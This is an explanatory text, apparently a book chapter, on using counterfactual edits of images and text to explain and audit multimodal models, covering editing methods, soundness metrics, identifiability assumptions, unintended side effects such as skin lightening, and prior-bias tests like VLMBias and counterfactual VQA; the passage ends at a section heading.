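Changing a model's input and comparing the outputs can help explain a prediction even when nobody can interpret the model's internal parts. But the comparison can mislead if the edit changes more than intended. If an edit meant to make a man's portrait look like a woman's also makes the person look ten years older, a difference in the salary the model predicts may come from age rather than gender. An assessor therefore has to choose an editing method and then check what it changed.

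### Ways to make the change

Text is the easiest input to change. Shukla describes a study by Moss-Racusin and colleagues in which faculty members assessed otherwise identical résumés from "John" or "Jennifer" for a laboratory manager's job, and favoured John. Changing the name takes little work, and anyone can check which words differ. But a biography may reveal gender in other ways, for instance by naming a women's college, and a new name may also suggest a different age or social class. Swapping pronouns also takes care, because "her" becomes "his" in some sentences and "him" in others.

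For images, an assessor can edit a real photograph. Chen and colleagues instruct an image editor to change only the face, mainly the skin and facial features, and to preserve the person's identity and age. The background, pose and clothing stay as they were in the photograph, but the hairstyle and accessories may change where the new face would otherwise look incoherent.

A diffusion model can instead generate both images from scratch. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by a text description. If it starts from the same noise with two descriptions that differ in one word, it tends to produce similar pictures, such as one of a male doctor and one of a female doctor. This approach, used to build the SocialCounterfactuals data set, can supply many combinations of attributes that are rare in real photographs. However, neither picture shows a real applicant,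 and the model's stereotypes can affect both.

A disentangled representation offers more direct control. The assessor encodes a portrait, changes the component for gender and decodes the result. If gender is in the shared part of a multimodal model's representation, one change can alter the portrait and the biography together. But anything else the component also encodes will change too. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) edits race by scaling features inside a diffusion model, and the edits often change the hairstyle as well.

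The most ambitious option is to learn a causal model that includes the image itself. De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, assume a known graph of causes in which attributes such as age and sex affect the image. They learn the equations with neural networks and use a hierarchical variational autoencoder, which has codes at several levels of detail, for the image. Each pixel follows

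$$x=\mu(z,a)+\sigma(z,a)\,\epsilon$$

where $a$ stands for the attributes, $z$ for the codes and $\epsilon$ for the remaining noise. The calculation then follows the same three steps as the salary example. Suppose the decoder predicts a brightness of 0.60 for one pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the actual brightness is 0.65. The noise is then $\epsilon=0.5$. If the decoder predicts 0.40 with the same standard deviation once the attributes have changed, the pixel becomes $0.40+0.10\times0.5=0.45$.

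Of these methods, only this one also updates whatever the changed attribute causes. For example, in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) use a graph in which smiling opens the mouth, so an edit that adds a smile also changes the mouth. They replace the autoencoder with a diffusion model. They run its steps backwards to turn the portrait into noise, then forwards with new attributes to produce the edited portrait. They also encode the portrait's high-level content in a separate vector that stays fixed during the edit. Without guidance, a technique described below, adding this vector cut the average pixel error when reproducing an unchanged face from 0.034 to 0.007.

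The drawback is that this approach requires more assumptions. Someone has to supply the graph and the attribute labels, and the noise terms must be independent of one another.

### Why changing one modality can mislead

Suppose an assessor edits a man's portrait to look like a woman's, but the biography still says "he". The input now contradicts itself, and the model may react to the contradiction. Here are an invented model's salaries, in thousands of dollars, for all four combinations:

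| | Man's face | Woman's face | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He" in the biography | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| "She" in the biography | 92 | 96 | 94 |
| Column mean | 96 | 93 | 94.5 |

Editing only the face lowers the salary by \$10,000, while editing the face and the pronoun together lowers it by \$4,000. In the additive split from EMAP, a woman's face lowers the salary by \$3,000 on average and "she" lowers it by \$1,000, which accounts for the \$4,000. Editing only the face lowers it by the same \$3,000, plus \$7,000 for the mismatch between the face and the pronoun.

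One way to avoid a mismatch between modalities is to change every modality that expresses the attribute. Another is to make the unedited modality neutral, as Chen and colleagues did with the biographies. Running all four combinations of original and edited modalities takes more work but measures the mismatch directly.

A contradiction can also arise within one image when a new face is placed on an unchanged body. Chen and colleagues checked for this in their multiple-choice tasks by looking only at images whose edited gender matched that of the person in the source photograph. The gender gaps remained, so mismatched bodies were probably not the main cause.

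### Three measures of soundness

Nobody has a photograph of the same applicant as a woman, so an assessor can't compare the edited image with the correct answer. *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro et al., 2023) instead tests whether a generator satisfies rules that hold for counterfactuals in any causal model. The generator takes an image $x$, its attributes $a$ and the target attributes $a^*$, and returns an edited image $\hat f(x,a,a^*)$.

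Composition requires an edit that changes nothing to return the original image. With $d$ for a distance between images and $\hat f^{(m)}$ for $m$ applications in a row, the error is

$$\text{composition}^{(m)}=d\big(x,\ \hat f^{(m)}(x,a,a)\big)$$

Reversibility requires an edit followed by its reverse to return the original. Let $\hat p$ be one such round trip:

$$\hat p(x,a,a^*)=\hat f\big(\hat f(x,a,a^*),a^*,a\big),\qquad \text{reversibility}^{(m)}=d\big(x,\ \hat p^{(m)}(x,a,a^*)\big)$$

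Effectiveness requires the edited image to have the requested attribute. Let $\hat f_k$ change only attribute $k$, and let $\widehat{Pa}_k$ be a classifier or regression that reads this attribute from an image:

$$\text{effectiveness}_k=d_k\Big(\widehat{Pa}_k\big(\hat f_k(x,a_k,a_k^*)\big),\ a_k^*\Big)$$

For discrete attributes, $d_k$ is usually the share of correct readings, so higher is better.

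Repeating an edit that should change nothing exposes small errors that build up. On images of coloured digits, a variational autoencoder had a composition error of 5.98 after one pass and 17.36 after ten. A version that ignored the input image had an error of 19.04, so after ten passes little of the original digit was left.

The reversibility test makes sense only if the image and its attributes determine the noise. For example, an edit might correctly add a hat that covers the person's hair. The edited image no longer shows what the hair looked like, so removing the hat may not restore the original, and even a perfect edit may fail the test.

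#### A generator that does nothing

Monteiro and colleagues tested two deliberately bad generators. One always returned the original image, and the other generated a new digit without using the original. The table also includes a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real.

| Generator | Composition error | Reversibility error | Requested digit appears |
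|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the original | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.50% |
| Ignores the original | 19.04 | 19.04 | 97.08% |
| Variational autoencoder | 5.98 | 7.67 | 98.68% |
| GAN | 4.92 | 9.22 | 94.28% |

A generator that returns the original image unchanged scores perfectly on composition and reversibility. Its failure shows up only in effectiveness, because the requested digit appears about as often as it would by chance.

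Real methods can come close to this failure. Wu, McConnell and Iriondo (2024) explain in *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* that a model trained only to reconstruct images can ignore the attribute it receives, because the image's code already contains everything needed to reconstruct the image. When Rasal and colleagues compared methods on handwritten digits, an earlier diffusion method called DiffSCM had the lowest reversibility error but produced the requested digit only 17% of the time.

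Wu and colleagues address this by generating counterfactuals during training and applying two further penalties. The first penalises edited examples that don't look like real examples with the new attribute, so that the edit takes effect. The second penalises edited examples that don't encode to nearly the same code as the original, so that the individual stays recognisable.

Preserving the original input often conflicts with making the requested change. For the smiling attribute in celebrity portraits, Monteiro and colleagues found a composition error of 3.66 and an effectiveness score (F1) of 0.848 when they carried over all 42 of a portrait's codes. When they carried over only eight, effectiveness rose to 0.933, but the composition error rose to 20.89. Assessors should therefore consider both measures together.

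#### A classifier with its own bias

An effectiveness score is only as reliable as the classifier used to compute it. Suppose that most women in the training portraits have long hair. A classifier may learn to predict gender partly from hair length, and an edit that only lengthened a man's hair would then count as a successful change of gender. The generator may have learned the same shortcut from the same data.

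Monteiro and colleagues measured this effect by giving most digits a typical colour. A classifier trained on these images correctly identified 90.67% of digits in unbiased test images, compared with 99.18% for one trained on unbiased images. Resampling the biased data to make digit and colour independent raised accuracy to 96.70%. Using the weaker classifiers only slightly changed the ranking of the generators, which supports using them to compare generators but gives less support for using them to judge whether a generator is good enough.

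Resampling works only if the data contain at least some examples of every combination of attributes. The results below show the colour error, in percentage points of the colour scale, after an edit that should have changed only the digit, for a variational autoencoder trained on each kind of data.

| Training data | Without resampling | With resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Digit and colour independent | 1.29 | not needed |
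| Correlated, with 1% of colours drawn at random | 8.52 | 2.31 |
| Correlated, with some combinations missing | 10.74 | 6.38 |

The 1% of exceptions made it possible to repair most of the damage. For portraits, this suggests looking for rare combinations, such as older women in surgical dress, before training any model.

The three measures also leave gaps. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) adds realism, which compares the edited images as a group with real ones, and minimality, which checks whether the edit changed more than it needed to. In *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025), for four of the brain regions studied, every model tested had larger errors on attributes that should have stayed the same than on the intended change. One GAN also enlarged the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled spaces, after repeated edits and reversals.

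### Why data alone cannot settle a counterfactual

A generator could pass every test so far and still give the wrong answer. Let $g$ be 0 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let $x$ measure how broadly a person smiles, from 0 to 1. Let $u$ stand for everything else that affects the smile, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Here are two causal models:

$$\text{Model A: } x=u \text{ for both values of } g$$

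$$\text{Model B: } x=u \text{ if } g=0,\qquad x=1-u \text{ if } g=1$$

If $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so is $1-u$. The two models therefore predict the same distribution of smiles within each gender. Even an experiment that could assign $g$ at random would not distinguish them, because it would produce these same distributions. Nobody observes the same person, with the same $u$, under both values of $g$.

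A man with $x=0.2$ has $u=0.2$. If he had been a woman, his smile would have been 0.2 under model A and 0.8 under model B. The soundness measures can't distinguish the models either. Both models return 0.2 when nothing is changed and when $g$ is changed and then changed back. Both are also fully effective if the rest of the portrait shows $g$ clearly.

Choosing between the models requires an assumption. For a single number like $x$, it is enough to assume that $u$ is independent of $g$ and that $x$ always increases with $u$, which rules out model B. The counterfactual value for a man at the 20th percentile of smiling among men is then the 20th percentile among women, which the data determine.

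An image has thousands of pixel values, so "increases" needs a wider meaning. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, start from the condition that, for any two noise vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$ and the same attributes $a$,

$$\big(f(a,u_1)-f(a,u_2)\big)\cdot(u_1-u_2)\ \ge\ 0$$

Model B fails this test because the left side is $(0.8-0.5)\times(0.2-0.5)=-0.09$ when $u_1=0.2$, $u_2=0.5$ and $g=1$. In several dimensions the condition is not enough, because it still allows the 45-degree rotation of normal noise that was a problem for disentanglement. They therefore also require an optimal transport map. Of all the maps that turn the noise distribution into the distribution of images with given attributes, this one moves the points by the smallest average squared distance. Yann Brenier proved that only one such map exists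 under fairly general conditions.

Their main result assumes the following:

- The noise is independent of the attributes, so no hidden cause affects both.
- The noise is spread evenly over a cube with as many dimensions as the image.
- For each set of attributes, the images have a positive, bounded density over a bounded, convex region.
- The true mechanism is the optimal transport map.

The method depends mostly on the last assumption, which the usual kinds of data can't test. In the smile example, this assumption selects model A. If the world actually followed model B, the method would still give 0.2, and no survey or experiment would reveal the mistake. The paper also covers cases with hidden common causes, where certain additional variables can partly replace the assumption.

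The transport method did well in tests where the right answer was known. In one test, the noise sets the two axes of an ellipse and the attribute is an angle. The model is given one point on the ellipse and must predict where it would lie at every other angle. The average error was 0.76% with the transport method and 2.30% with the same type of network without it. An earlier method had an error of 607%.

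Nobody knows the correct counterfactual for a chest X-ray, so De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues had to return to the soundness measures. When they edited race, a race classifier's score on the edited images was within 0.05 percentage points of its score on real ones, compared with a gap of 8.64 points for the 2023 method. They warn that good scores on these measures are not evidence of causal validity.

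Many bias tests don't need this kind of validity. To test whether a model's output changes when the face changes, researchers need only a realistic face that differs in the intended way and no other. The assumptions matter for claims about what would have happened to a particular applicant.

### What else edits change

Even the weaker requirement, that nothing else should change, is hard to meet. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026), the largest test so far, evaluated about a million images from six popular editors. Each portrait went through four edits in a row, such as a new hair colour, a hat or a turn of the head. The editors made about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions, with rates for individual editors ranging from 14 to 68. For example, asking for a bob cut often straightened the hair or turned it brown.

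Almost all the editors made more unrequested changes to images of dark-skinned men, and most also made more to older faces. Several also preserved the identity of young people better. An audit that uses such edits would compare groups using inputs of unequal quality.

The counts are uncertain. Nair and colleagues used a multimodal model to list each portrait's attributes before and after an edit, and the model agreed with human annotators about 80% of the time. Some of the recorded changes may be errors, and the model may have missed other changes. The study also did not request edits to race or gender, which might have other side effects.

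A particular concern is that image editors can change skin colour without being asked to. Seo, Hong and colleagues (*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, 2026) ran three editors on 84 portraits balanced by race, gender and age. Each portrait was edited with 20 instructions, such as showing the person as a chief executive or a wheelchair user, and none mentioned race, skin or gender. Two AI judges rated the skin as lighter in 62 to 71% of the 5,040 results, depending on the editor. The share was 72 to 75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for White people. The judges also rated apparent race as changed in 14% of the edits to Indian portraits, compared with 1% for White ones.

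Human raters confirmed that the effect differed by race, but they saw a smaller effect. On a scale where 3 means no change and higher values mean lighter skin, they gave the three editors average scores of 3.18 to 3.22 for a sample of 500 images. The AI judges gave 3.46 to 3.64 for the same images, so the headline percentages are probably too high. The AI judges also rated the success of the requested edits higher than the human raters did.

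Suppose an assessor used one of these editors to test whether wearing a doctor's white coat raises the salary a model predicts. For many Black applicants, the edit would also lighten the skin, so the difference in predicted salary would combine the effects of both changes. More detailed instructions can reduce this problem. When Seo and colleagues added a description of the person's skin tone, features and hair, the race-change score of the worst editor fell by 1.48 points on a five-point scale for Black portraits, 1.23 for Indian portraits and 0.06 for White portraits.

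#### Where the side effects come from

Unintended changes in a counterfactual can come from correlations in the training data. Rasal and colleagues noticed that adding or removing a smile sometimes removed hair or glasses. They reduced the problem by giving the model more attributes, such as baldness and hats, and holding these fixed during the edit. *AttDiff-GAN* (2026) reports that two older editors changed a person's apparent gender when used to remove a smile.

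Another source is guidance, which diffusion models use to follow instructions more closely. At each step, the model estimates the noise in the image once with the requested attributes, giving $\epsilon_c$, and once without them, giving $\epsilon_\varnothing$. It then exaggerates the difference by a factor $\omega$:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+\omega\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

The requested attributes include the ones that should stay the same. If the request is "smiling, male, young" and only the smile is new, a guidance factor of 2.5 also exaggerates maleness and youth. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) shows a portrait in which strong guidance towards a smile also made the person look older and added glasses.

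One proposed remedy is to use separate guidance factors for the attributes that should change and those that should not. In a test that edited the patient's sex in chest X-rays, ordinary guidance raised classifiers' scores for detecting the other attributes by 10.7 points. Separate factors raised them by only 0.6 points, and the intended change remained strong. The 2023 autoencoder method raised them by 9.0 points, so guidance is not the only cause of these unintended changes. The remedy also requires labelled attributes and a decision about which ones the edit should affect, and a plain-language instruction doesn't provide either.

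A different hairstyle counts as a side effect only if the question is about facial features alone, not about everything that gender brings about.

### A checklist

1. Write down which attribute will change, what it causes and what must stay fixed. Do this before looking at any outputs, because it decides what counts as an error.
2. Find every place where the input expresses the attribute, including names, pronouns, clothing and job history. Change them all, make them neutral or test all the combinations.
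3. Choose the simplest method that fits the question. Rewriting a name needs no causal model, but a claim about what would have happened to one applicant does.
4. Check that the data contain the unusual combinations of attributes. If some are missing, collect them or restrict the test to the combinations that exist.
5. Run the generator with no change requested, several times in a row, and measure the composition error. Compare edited images with these outputs as well as with the originals, so that blur and other traces of the generator appear on both sides.
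6. Measure effectiveness with a classifier trained on balanced data, and have people judge a sample.
7. Measure the attributes that should not have changed, such as apparent age, skin tone, expression and hair. Report the results for each demographic group, because an acceptable average can hide a large error in one group.
8. Reverse the edit and compare the result with the original, unless the edit hides something that no method could restore.
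9. Discard failed edits by a rule fixed in advance, and report how many were lost from each group. If one group loses more, the remaining cases may no longer be comparable.
10. Repeat the main comparison with a second generator. If the conclusion changes, it depends on how the images were made.
11. For any claim about an individual, state the causal graph and the assumption that makes the answer unique.

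## Using counterfactual inputs to find what a model relies on

An assessor with valid counterfactual inputs can test whether a model's answer depends on the evidence that should decide it, by changing only that evidence and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. In the salary example, the assessor could change "25 years" in the head of surgery's biography to "2 years". If the model recommends a typical doctor's salary both times, it is not using the length of the career.

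When a question has one right answer, a response to the changed input can match the new evidence, match the usual answer, or match neither. If the model often gives the usual answer, that suggests prior bias, while many answers that match neither suggest that it can't process the evidence properly. The test should also include the original inputs, because a model that had only learned to avoid usual answers could do well on the changed ones.

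### Familiar images with one thing changed

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, applied this test to pictures of familiar things. For example, they gave animals an extra leg and added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. Their benchmark, VLMBias, has 1,392 images, counting each picture at three sizes. People checked the generated images and rejected poor ones. The questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", did not hint at an answer.

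Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all identified every subject and answered every counting question correctly on 66 unaltered images. On VLMBias, their mean accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched what is usually true of the subject.

| Subject | Change | Correct | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Car and shoe logos | A changed element, such as an extra stripe | 6.13% | 92.99% |
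| National flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | Shapes redrawn so that the well-known answer is wrong | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44% | 43.45% |

The illusions raise the overall accuracy above the models' accuracy on altered images, because half of the illusion images were unaltered and the well-known answer was right for those. On the yes-or-no questions about illusions, the models were correct for 78.02% of the unaltered images and 23.74% of the altered ones. Without the illusions, mean accuracy falls to 11.4% and the share of usual answers rises to 80.1%.

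Vo and colleagues invented the grids, so the models could not have memorised them. In a grid, the "usual answer" is instead the one that fits the surrounding cells. Patterns in the image itself, as well as in the training data, can therefore mislead a model.

### Prior knowledge or weak perception?

The perfect score on unaltered images shows that the models had learned the usual facts, but not that they could count, since recalling that a puma has four legs gives the same answer as counting them. The failures on altered images could therefore mean either that prior knowledge overrode the visual information or that the model failed to detect the fifth leg. The high share of usual answers fits both explanations, because a model that misses one of five legs also answers "four".

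Vo and colleagues ran controls that rule out simple faults in the pictures. They showed the animal images to 78 people, who counted the legs correctly on 50% of the altered images after 0.2 seconds and on 93.75% after two seconds, so the extra legs are easy to see. Image size made little difference to the models, whose accuracy rose only from 15.43% at the smallest size to 18.28% at the largest.

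Other controls suggest that the models rely on prior knowledge. When Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name above the picture, such as "Adidas" above the four-striped logo, accuracy fell from 17.05% to 12.56%. The stripes were as visible as before, so the name must have made the usual answer more likely. Removing the background raised accuracy to 38.14% and lowered the share of usual answers to 35.12%. But the share of answers that were neither correct nor usual rose from about 7% to about 27%, which suggests that the models still counted poorly even when less of the picture prompted the usual answer.

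A probe gives more direct evidence of what a model detects in an image. Vo and colleagues tested a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision-S, on pictures of mammals with four or five legs. A linear probe on the output of the model's vision encoder distinguished the two with 95.26% accuracy. The full model scored 49.71%, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. A probe on the last layer of the language model still reached 89.08%, so the information had not been lost before that point.

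Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides the visual evidence. That is plausible, but the probe may have detected traces that the image generator left when it added a leg, not the leg itself. The same model also did badly at telling four plain rectangles from five, a task with no usual answer to rely on. Its accuracy was only 65.52%, while a probe on its vision encoder reached 99.42%.

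Worked examples in the prompt had different effects on two of the larger models. Vo and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 and o4-mini one four-legged and one five-legged animal, each correctly labelled, before asking about a new one. GPT-4.1's accuracy on animals rose from 9.52% to 25.27%, while o4-mini's rose only from 0.18% to 1.84%. They then described the labels as verified and added a hint that the new animal had an unusual number of legs:

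| Model, with examples and hint | Correct | Usual answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.81% | 30.40% | 8.79% |
| o4-mini | 8.30% | 13.04% | 78.66% |

With the hint, o4-mini mostly stopped giving the usual answer but still rarely gave the right one, so prior knowledge alone can't explain its errors. GPT-4.1's apparent recovery may not be real, because 68 of the 91 animals were five-legged mammals, and a model that used the hint and always answered "five" would score 75% without looking at the pictures.

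Together, these controls show that prior knowledge caused many of the errors and weak counting caused some, in proportions that differ between models. The benchmark's overall accuracy cannot separate the two causes.

Vo and colleagues also tried to improve accuracy by changing only the prompt. Telling the models to rely only on what was visible raised accuracy by 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.70. Training seems to matter more than prompting. Moondream-2B, a small model with a counting function that marks each object's location, answered 74.36% of the animal questions correctly.

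The five original models date from the first half of 2025. Vo and colleagues later added Grok 4, which scored 17.71% overall, and GPT-5, which scored 30.72%. GPT-5 counted chess pieces correctly 84.72% of the time but animal legs only 4.76%, so progress on one kind of image did not carry over to another.

### What examples in the prompt reveal

Adding examples to the prompt can also be a more careful way to separate the two explanations. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, reason that examples change neither the model's parameters nor the picture in question, so if they correct an error, the model probably already had the visual ability it needed. They tested this on animal legs, animal colours, the shapes of traffic signs, the direction an object faces and the position of one object relative to another. The main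 set had 650 ordinary images and 510 altered ones.

The examples covered the possible answers evenly and, where possible, included as many ordinary images as altered ones. A model therefore could not improve just by repeating the most common answer among the examples. Five open-weight models of similar size all improved on the main set:

| Model | No examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 69.9% | 79.6% |
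| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 49.1% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.1% | 74.5% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 52.4% | 70.6% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 75.2% | 86.6% |

Examples raised accuracy much more on altered images than on ordinary ones. With 16 examples, the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, gained 27.2 points on altered images and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32B version gained 15.1 points on altered images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. Learning the format of the answer should help about equally on both kinds of image, so it probably doesn't explain these totals by itself.

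There was little room for improvement on ordinary images, so the difference in gains is not conclusive. The small losses are more informative, because a model that had only learned to expect odd pictures would start giving unusual answers to ordinary ones. Something like this may have happened in leg counting, where the 32B model lost 7.0 points on ordinary images, though it gained far more (32.6 points) on altered ones.

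Wang and colleagues also used an interpretability method to find the parts of the models' image representations that encoded the subject's identity, such as "peacock". They then blocked those parts while the model answered, without giving it any examples. Gemma-4 31B's accuracy on leg counting rose from 40.9% to 58.8%, and Qwen3-VL 32B's rose by 14.2 points. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts worked less well on all five tasks in both models, so the gains probably did not come merely from giving the model less to process.

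The examples did not give the model an ability it lacked. On 450 pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes, which have no usual count, the examples helped with some counts and hurt with others. Gains on altered animals were also smaller when the animals had four or five legs, where counting is harder. The smaller Qwen3-VL models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, improved less, and their gains were less concentrated on altered images.

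These results are consistent with the mixed findings from VLMBias. Many errors come from giving the usual answer, which a larger model can be led to abandon, but some come from weak counting. The results also show that a model's reliance on prior knowledge depends on the prompt, so an assessor should test the model with the prompt people will use.

### Subtracting the effect of the question

An older approach estimates how much of each prediction comes from the question alone and corrects for it. Researchers developed it for visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a photograph, usually by choosing from a fixed list. A model can often guess the answer from the question without using the photograph. On an early data set, answering "tennis" to every question about sport was right about 40% of the time.

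Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, describe the problem with a causal graph. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image, $A$ the answer and $K$ the knowledge that the model obtains by combining question and image:

$$Q\to A,\qquad V\to A,\qquad (Q,V)\to K\to A$$

The direct path from the question $Q$ to the answer $A$ represents language bias, a kind of prior bias. Measuring it means calculating what the model would answer if it had the question but neither the image nor the combined knowledge. This counterfactual input exists only in the calculation, so no photograph is edited.

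Three branches of the network score each possible answer. One uses the question ($z_q$), one the image ($z_v$) and one both together ($z_k$). In one version of the method, the final score is $\log\sigma(z_q+z_v+z_k)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A missing input gets a learned constant $c$ that is the same for every answer. The total effect of question and image, and the direct effect of the question, are then

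$$TE=\log\sigma(z_q+z_v+z_k)-\log\sigma(3c)$$

$$NDE=\log\sigma(z_q+2c)-\log\sigma(3c)$$

The method chooses the answer with the largest difference $TE-NDE$. Suppose the question is what colour the bananas are, the photograph shows green ones, and $c=0$. The branch scores here are invented:

| Answer | $z_q$ | $z_v$ | $z_k$ | Total effect | Direct effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
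| Yellow | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Green | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Blue | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1.43 | −0.62 | −0.81 |

The uncorrected model answers "yellow". Nearly all of that score comes from the question, so "green" wins after the subtraction.

Niu and colleagues want to remove the harmful part of the language effect and keep the useful part, such as the fact that "what colour" calls for a colour, but the formula does not guarantee this. Suppose the combined branch mistakenly gave "blue" a score of 1 instead of −1. "Blue" would then win with a difference of 0.62, even though both the question and the image favour "green" over "blue". This happens because the logistic function flattens out at high values, so an answer that the question already supports can gain little. The result also depends on the constant $c$. With $c=2$ and the original scores, the subtraction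 would change so little that "yellow" would win again. Niu and colleagues therefore fit $c$ so that the question-only distribution is about as sharp as the full one.

#### Results on reweighted and ordinary tests

The main test was VQA-CP v2, which regroups questions from VQA v2, an ordinary data set, so that answers common in training are rare in the test. UpDn and S-MRL were standard models at the time. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and those in the last column come from models retrained on VQA v2.

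| Model | Reweighted, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | Ordinary, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.74 | 42.27 | 11.93 | 46.05 | 63.48 |
| UpDn with subtraction | 53.55 | 91.15 | 13.03 | 44.97 | 63.54 |
| S-MRL | 38.46 | 42.85 | 12.81 | 43.20 | 63.10 |
| S-MRL with subtraction | 55.05 | 90.61 | 21.50 | 45.61 | 60.94 |

The overall gain of 14 to 17 points was among the best at the time for methods that add no training data, but most of it came from yes-or-no questions. UpDn became slightly worse on "other" questions, which have many possible answers and are harder to guess.

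Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) explain in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* why gains of this kind can mislead. In VQA-CP, the answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in training. The researchers built a program that ignores the image and guesses at random, favouring answers that were rare in training for that type of question. It got 83.25% of the yes-or-no questions right, but almost none of the questions in the "other" category.

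Results on VQA v2 do not rule out this explanation. That data set pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so a model retrained on it has weaker regularities to reverse. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on questions that follow the training frequencies. Niu and colleagues report such a test in their supplement, where S-MRL with subtraction got 66.24% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 90.61% on the reweighted test. Better use of the image would not explain why accuracy is 24 points higher when the usual answers are reversed, so at least part of the gain probably came from favouring rare answers.

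#### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding revived the idea of subtraction for large generative models. It runs the model a second time on an input designed to cause errors, such as a distorted image, and suppresses the answers that this input makes more likely. It needs no training, and it seemed to stop models from describing objects that are not in the picture.

Later work disputes this. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) calls the improvements on POPE, a common hallucination test, highly misleading. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) finds that the contrastive adjustment contains no information about whether a question involves a hallucination. In free-form text, the improvement comes from an accompanying rule that discards unlikely words, which brings the output closer to greedy decoding, where the model always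 picks the most likely next word. A fair comparison therefore needs greedy decoding as a baseline and a control that makes the same kind of adjustment without any meaningful structure.

### When random cues work as well as real ones

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) provides the clearest example of such a control. It examines HINT and SCR, two methods that use human guidance, such as maps of where people looked when answering the question, to train a model to base its answers on the relevant parts of an image. Both methods had improved accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by 8 to 10 points, and the natural explanation was that the models now relied on those parts.

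Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the wrong regions. In one version, they inverted the human scores, so the model learned to use the parts people had found irrelevant. In two others, they gave the regions random scores, either fixed throughout training or redrawn on every pass through the data. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over five runs.

| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
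|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn alone) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn each time | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The choice of regions made almost no difference. The versions of each method showed no statistically significant differences, and the versions with wrong regions got the same questions right and wrong as the original in about 90% of cases.

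Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra training works by making the model rely less on how common each answer is. UpDn's accuracy on its own training data fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%, depending on the version. Relying less on common answers helps when the test reverses the usual answers but hurts otherwise, and accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 64.4% to between 59.1% and 61.5%. To check this explanation, they added a penalty that uses no information about regions and pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. The model reached 48.9% when they applied the penalty to a fixed 1% of the training data.

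A higher score on a test designed to expose prior bias therefore doesn't show that a model improved for the right reason. Suppose a team trains the salary model to pay more attention to the lines about experience, and its predictions for unusual careers become more accurate. The team should repeat the training with randomly chosen lines. If accuracy improves just as much, the attention to experience did not cause the improvement. Wang and colleagues' blocking experiment passes this kind of test because random blocking helped less.

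The human guidance did make the models rely on relevant regions more often, although it did not make them more accurate. Shrestha and colleagues also checked whether the region that most influenced each correct answer was among the three most relevant ones. This was true of 29.76% of correct answers with HINT and 19.78% with SCR. These rates are low, but higher than those with irrelevant or random regions.

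One possible reason is that the models' input often lacked the relevant information. The systems of that period relied on features from a separate object detector rather than processing the photograph directly, and the detector could miss or misidentify the object in question. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that these methods can work much better when the features used in training and testing contain the relevant content.

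## Measuring social bias with counterfactual inputs

An audit for social bias changes only an attribute that should not affect the output, such as an applicant's apparent race or gender, and checks whether the model still recommends the same salary. Because the assessor compares the model's outputs with one another, they do not need to know the correct salary. A test for prior bias instead uses an edit that changes the correct answer, such as giving an animal a fifth leg so that the correct leg count becomes "five".

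### Why ordinary photographs are not enough

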